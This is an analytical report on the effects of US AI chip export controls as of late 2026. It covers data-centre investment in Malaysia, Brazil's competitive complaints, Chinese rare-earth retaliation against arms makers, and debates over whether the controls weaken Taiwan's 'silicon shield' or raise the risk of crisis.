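The November 2026 licence requirement was barely two weeks old in early December, so all figures for its effects are forecasts. Most concern Malaysia, which has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. Data-centre and cloud projects made up 35% of all investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026.

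The Malaysian bank CIMB expects Malaysia to lose more than any other country in South-East Asia. In its worst case, data centres are disrupted for six months and developers postpone a quarter of the capacity under construction. This would lower economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. That is roughly $1 billion in an economy of about $500 billion. The economy grew by 5.5% in the third quarter of 2026, so even the worst case would be a small setback nationally, but it could be serious for Johor, where Malaysia's data centres are concentrated.

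Nobody outside the industry knows how much of Malaysia's data centre business depends on Chinese customers. The country's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said that Western companies dominate its large cloud operations, but the trade ministry has no details of operators' customers in China. An analyst at MBSB Research said in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) that operators never had to disclose those details, and that those renting out only space and power may not know who uses the machines. ChinaTalk's estimate that the largest Johor sites mostly serve Chinese tenants suggests that the minister was too optimistic about AI chips in particular.

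Investment has not collapsed, but investors are becoming more selective, according to a property consultant in Johor cited in The Straits Times' *Sudden chill amid a boom* (2026). Analysts expect the industry to shift towards companies with American headquarters, because they need no licence to receive the chips. Kenanga Investment Bank expects little effect on Malaysian builders, since their clients are mostly Google, Amazon and Microsoft, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* (2026). Only 55 of Malaysia's 117 approved data centres were operating in November, so companies that depend on Chinese tenants may have to redesign or sell unfinished projects.

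CIMB's ranking implies smaller losses for Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, but some of their companies are directly involved. On 24 November Washington blacklisted the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed and six related entities in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The tenants at Indonesia's new Batam sites are probably Chinese, and replacements for such large clusters would have to be found within a few months.

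These accounts describe no comparable Chinese rental business in Brazil, where the complaint is about competition. A Brazilian cloud company must apply for each purchase of advanced chips and wait, while Amazon's local subsidiary is exempt. ABES, which represents about 2,000 Brazilian software and technology companies, says this puts local firms at a disadvantage, according to Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026). Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips* reports that the government has set up a task force and may contest the rule, although officials were not greatly worried in the first days.

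### What cloud firms, start-ups and researchers have to do

Data centres outside the five countries also have new duties, because exporters must now ask them how they check who owns their customers. *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm Katten, advises operators to write bans on Chinese use into contracts, with rights to audit and cut off customers, and to add up the compute each corporate group rents across linked sites. It also recommends that lenders treat breaches as grounds for demanding early repayment of a loan.

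The limit is low for a modern cluster. According to The National Law Review's calculations, 223 B300s or four of Nvidia's 72-chip racks would exceed it. A small operator with one Chinese-owned customer could therefore need a licence. The rules for recommender systems are unclear. Katten notes that the regulation exempts them, while the preamble implies that their operators need a licence after 90 days.

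Screening customers costs small companies more per chip. In a hypothetical case where screening costs $1 million a year, an operator renting out 1,000 chips around the clock would pay about 11 cents per chip-hour, or 6% of a $2 price. An operator with 100,000 chips and the same screening bill would pay about a tenth of a cent. This is why the rule favours the largest companies even where it exempts nobody.

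Start-ups and university laboratories in the five countries can still rent computing power from an American cloud company's local data centre. A Malaysian laboratory that wants its own H100 server now generally needs a licence, and a local cloud company may take longer to expand. Users in these countries will probably have less choice and depend more on American providers, and they may pay higher prices. No one has yet measured any loss of research. The rule will affect Chinese users abroad most.

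### Whether other countries will turn to Chinese AI

In its filings, Nvidia warns investors of a longer-run cost, saying that the controls have already led customers outside China to design American chips out of their products and foreign governments to ask its customers to buy from competitors. It doesn't name any of these customers or give figures. Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in such filings, and Nvidia has campaigned against the controls.

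Foreign buyers do not seem to be leaving Nvidia in large numbers. Customers headquartered outside the United States provided about $37 billion of its revenue in the quarter to July 2026, or 38%, up from $14 billion, or 30%, a year earlier. The figure overstates foreign demand because some of these customers are manufacturers that build servers for American companies, but such growth would be unlikely if many foreign buyers were leaving.

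Chinese chips cannot currently replace Nvidia's abroad. Huawei cannot meet demand at home, and if it exported a quarter of its 2026 production, it would supply only about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia. Sberbank's search for Chinese chips shows that buyers with no legal access to Nvidia's will look for alternatives, but Russia is a special case. Chinese chips could become a realistic replacement around 2030 if Huawei gets enough memory and other countries still fear that Washington will cut off their chip supply.

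Chinese models have spread much faster because anyone can download them. Nvidia says that restricting models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi could damage its business because open models increase demand for its chips among developers around the world. A company in Brazil that runs Qwen on Nvidia hardware adds to both China's influence in AI and American chip revenue. In 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the American company from which many developers download open models.

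This complicates the claim that the controls are giving China the world AI market. The controls may have encouraged Chinese laboratories to release their models, but nobody has had to buy a Chinese chip to use them. Nvidia says the US government is considering limits on the company's support for Chinese open models. Such limits would probably push foreign users towards other chip makers, since the models would remain available.

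Selling more chips to China could also help Chinese AI spread abroad. The Institute for Progress warns that with enough H200 chips, Chinese cloud companies could serve foreign customers and take business from American ones. Moonshot's halt on new subscriptions to Kimi K3 suggests a chip shortage limits what Chinese companies can sell abroad, though it hardly limits downloads of their models.

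## Chinese retaliation and the question of Taiwan

The controls also harm the militaries of the countries that impose them. China refines most of the rare earths used in Western missiles and aircraft, and it has barred American arms makers from buying them, at first in direct response to a chip rule. Some analysts fear much greater harm, arguing that China has less to lose by attacking Taiwan if it cannot buy the island's best chips.

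### The ban of December 2024 and the truce

On 2 December 2024 BIS announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory. China's commerce ministry replied the next day with a notice, translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024). It bans exports of dual-use items (goods with both civilian and military uses) to American military users or for military purposes. It also stops nearly all exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, and orders stricter checks on graphite. Gallium is used in radar chips, germanium in infrared lenses and antimony in ammunition. The ministry also threatened legal action against anyone in a third country who passes these goods on to Americans.

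Beijing in effect copied Washington's two kinds of export control, one on sales to military buyers and one on sales to an entire country. The military control poses the same difficulty for Beijing as for Washington, because a gallium exporter cannot easily tell whether the metal will end up in a radar or a phone charger.

In April 2025, during the dispute over President Trump's tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Magnet exports fell sharply for two months and some carmakers halted part of their production, according to TRT World's *China streamlines rare earth export licences*. In July BIS dropped a new licence requirement on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing magnets for American firms, the Congressional Research Service reports. This is the clearest case of China using minerals to loosen an American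 chip restriction. Beijing widened the rare-earth rules in October, then suspended some of its measures for a year after Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea at the end of that month.

| Chinese measure | Began | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No dual-use exports to American military users | December 2024 | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
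| Licences for seven rare earths and their magnets | April 2025 | In force, with year-long permits for some civilian customers |
| Wider rare-earth controls | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The truce therefore restored supplies to civilian buyers but not to arms makers. *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), from the state-run Global Times, confirms that the ban on military users remained in place when the ministry extended the suspension in November 2026. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, interprets the notice the same way in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). In June, China had also barred dual-use exports to ten American firms, including two drone makers and the rare-earth miner MP Materials. Investing News Network's *China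 Hits US Rare Earths Companies with Export Curbs* (2026) reports that this was in response to the Pentagon listing Alibaba, Baidu and BYD as Chinese military companies.

Nobody has published a count of the military orders that Chinese exporters have refused. Chinese exports to the US of yttrium, which protects the hot parts of jet engines, rose in July 2026 (Smith, 2026, *China exports to US rise of rare earth critical to aerospace sector*), but airliners and fighters both need it, so the rise doesn't show whether military orders were filled.

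### Prices, delays and shortages in arms production

China mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 and refined 91%, according to The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). It produces 99% of the world's primary gallium but only 36% of its mined antimony, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

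The best-known reports of harm date from the summer of 2025. OODA Loop's *China Is Choking Supply of Critical Minerals to Western Defense Companies* reports that one supplier of drone parts to the American military delayed orders by up to two months while it looked for magnets from outside China, and that another company was offered samarium at 60 times the usual price. The software firm Govini counted more than 80,000 weapons components affected by the Chinese restrictions, the Daily Caller News Foundation reports. That count measures how widely arms makers use these minerals, not how many deliveries were late.

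Higher prices for critical minerals would not, on their own, add much to the cost of weapons. In *US faces new pressure to build weapons without China's rare earth magnets* (Tang, Funk and Ngowi, 2026), Anthony Balladon of the American refiner Phoenix Tailings says that a $150 million weapons system may contain only $20,000 to $30,000 worth of critical minerals. Even if all of them became 60 times more expensive, the system would cost about 1% more.

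Quantity matters much more, because a missile does not work without its magnet. Balladon puts American defence demand for samarium at 50 to 100 tons a year, while his company, one of the few that can make the metal, could produce about 200 kilograms. It aims for a capacity of 120 tons in 2027 or 2028. His company sells samarium, so he has reason to stress the shortage, but other companies have also changed suppliers. The magnet maker Arnold, whose products go into Tomahawk missiles, now gets samarium from a French plant that began separating it this year. The war with Iran makes any delay more serious. CSIS estimated in May that replacing the missiles already fired would take at least three years.

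US policy will cause some of the coming magnet shortage. From 1 January 2027, a Pentagon rule bars contractors from delivering magnets if any stage of production, from mining onwards, took place in China. The Vanguard USA's *Defense firms warn of Jan. 1 rare-earth magnet ban shortfall* (2026) reports that the Aerospace Industries Association expects no significant supply of suitable American material before 2028, and that testing it for use in weapons usually takes another one to two years. An opinion article, RealClearDefense's *Congress Must Keep China Out of Our Defense Supply Chains* (2026), is unsympathetic to the companies, which have known since a 2018 law that they would have to stop buying Chinese magnets. Once the rule applies, both governments will forbid much of the same trade, so China's ban will matter mainly where the Pentagon would have granted a waiver.

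Only part of the damage from China's export restrictions can be attributed to the chip controls. The ban of December 2024 was a response to them, but China introduced the licences that disrupted the magnet trade during a tariff war. It had also restricted rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010, during a dispute over islands. In January 2026 it banned dual-use exports to Japanese military users after Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could trigger a military response (Cash (2026), in *China clarifies ban on exports of dual-use items to Japan*). China can restrict such exports whether or not the United States sells it chips, and it does so in many kinds of dispute.

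The threat has not stopped Washington from tightening the controls either. China's commerce ministry said that the remote access rule of November 2026 violated understandings between the two presidents, and it warned of countermeasures. But the ministry extended the truce on minerals about a week after BIS announced the rule.

### Whether the controls weaken Taiwan's "silicon shield"

China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's. Many people have thought that this "silicon shield" protects the island, because a war would also deprive China of chips it cannot make. An article in Lawfare suggests that export controls could be weakening this protection, since China has less to lose in a war if it already cannot buy the best Taiwanese chips.

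A more worrying version of the argument is that America's lead in AI depends on TSMC's factories, so a blockade that stopped their exports would hurt American laboratories far more than Chinese ones that had already switched to Huawei chips. The controls would then have reduced the harm a blockade would do to China and given China a new benefit from imposing one. However, greater dependence on Taiwan also gives the United States more reason to defend the island.

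The November 2026 rule further reduced China's access. TSMC now refuses some Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer has an American licence, which leaves Chinese chip designers mostly with the older 28- and 40-nanometre processes (The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026)).

#### What China would still lose

The main reply is that AI chips are a small part of what China buys from Taiwan. TSMC also makes the phone processors of Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo, and Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers* cites an industry insider who expects Washington to license those after some delay. The Council on Foreign Relations has put China's self-sufficiency in chips at about 16% and its imports at over $400 billion a year. The Stimson Center's *Semiconductors and Taiwan's "Silicon Shield"* estimated in 2022 that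 TSMC filled 70% of the gap between China's chip production and its needs. Together these figures imply that TSMC supplies over half of China's chips, which seems too high because South Korean companies supply much of its memory. The figures are also several years old, and China has since built many factories for ordinary chips. But the dependence is still large, and many of the imported chips go into products that China exports.

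Even in AI, the controls have not ended China's reliance on Taiwan, because TSMC also makes nearly all the American-designed chips that Chinese companies still use. China could not replace these chips during a war.

#### Whether China could use captured factories

China might also attack to seize the factories, which the controls make more attractive to it. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the incentives would favour an invasion if TSMC could make its chips from Taiwanese inputs alone. But TSMC relies on foreign suppliers, for instance of lithography optics, so an invader would hold factories that soon stopped producing. McKinney (2024), in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, wants Taiwan's leaders to make that outcome certain by announcing in advance that they will not let the industry fall into an adversary's hands.

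These are good arguments against an invasion to seize TSMC, but they do not deter a government that only wants to stop the chips from reaching America. A blockade or a few missiles would achieve that, and so would carrying out the threat to disable the factories.

#### Politics and military strength

*Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (2024), published by Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a more restrained American foreign policy, treats the silicon shield as a claim Taiwan's leaders sometimes make. Its doubts are reasonable, because the Chinese Communist Party claimed Taiwan decades before TSMC existed. Beijing's decision probably depends less on chips than on whether it thinks an invasion would succeed, whether America and Japan would fight, and what Taiwan's government does. China's export ban, imposed within two months of Takaichi's remark about Japanese intervention,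 fits this view.

Supporters of the controls also argue that a chip shortage makes China less likely to risk a war, because worse AI lowers the PLA's chance of success. But there is still no public evidence that the controls have weakened the PLA in the field, and most of what an invasion needs, such as ships, missiles and trained crews, does not depend on data-centre chips.

Refusing to sell China finished chips weakens the shield, whereas restricting chipmaking tools would preserve it by prolonging China's reliance on imported chips. In *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors* (2023), Matthew Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, asked whether the United States and its allies should restrict tools more broadly to prolong that reliance, and acknowledged that doing so could be costly. Washington currently restricts some sales of both tools and finished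 chips.

#### Evidence that could decide between them

If China's reliance on Taiwanese chips helps deter it from attacking, Chinese pressure on Taiwan should grow after each cut in chip supplies by more than political events would explain. So far, politics seems to be the better explanation. The PLA's huge exercises of August 2022 followed a visit to Taipei by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, and came two months before the first general chip rule. However, governments use exercises to send messages and can hold them for years without deciding on war.

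China did not ask for access to TSMC in the 2025 trade talks, and it has turned away most of the H200s, which TSMC makes. It is therefore reducing its dependence on Taiwan for AI chips, so the shield would be weakening somewhat even without American controls. A sudden effort to stockpile ordinary Taiwanese chips, which the controls do not cover, would be more alarming, since China would have little reason to do so unless it expected supplies to stop.

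To test the claim about a weaker PLA, analysts would need to find a particular capability for a Taiwan campaign, such as tracking American ships, that a chip shortage had delayed. They would also need some sign that Chinese commanders had noticed the delay.

### Whether a widening AI lead makes a crisis more dangerous

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued that the world is safer if democracies have a large lead in AI. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that cooperate, until its rivals decide they are better off not competing. In January 2026 he called selling advanced AI chips to China a blunder with "incredible national security implications" (Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*).

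In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect that a state that saw a rival about to gain a decisive advantage through AI would try to sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and then perhaps with strikes on data centres. They do not oppose chip controls, and they want tighter tracking of AI chips. Because of the danger to Taiwan, they also want more of the chips made in the United States.

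The disagreement is partly about timing. Suppose Chinese leaders think they have a 40% chance of taking Taiwan today. If they expect the same chance in ten years, they can wait. If they expect American AI to reduce it to 20%, waiting would halve their chance, and leaders determined to take the island would want to attack early. But if the chance is already 20% and steady, they have little reason to attack and no reason to hurry. Expecting the American lead to grow can therefore provoke an attack, even though a lead that already exists tends to deter one. The controls are meant to make the lead grow, so the years when they start to work may be the most dangerous.

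Harithas, writing for CSIS, expects China to respond more quietly, hiding its progress to avoid "a premature clash" while it is vulnerable. He thinks Americans may not learn of major advances until one or two years later. Such caution would make war less likely for a time, but it would also leave Washington unsure how large its lead was. An American president who overestimated that lead might take risks over Taiwan and find China better prepared to respond than he expected.
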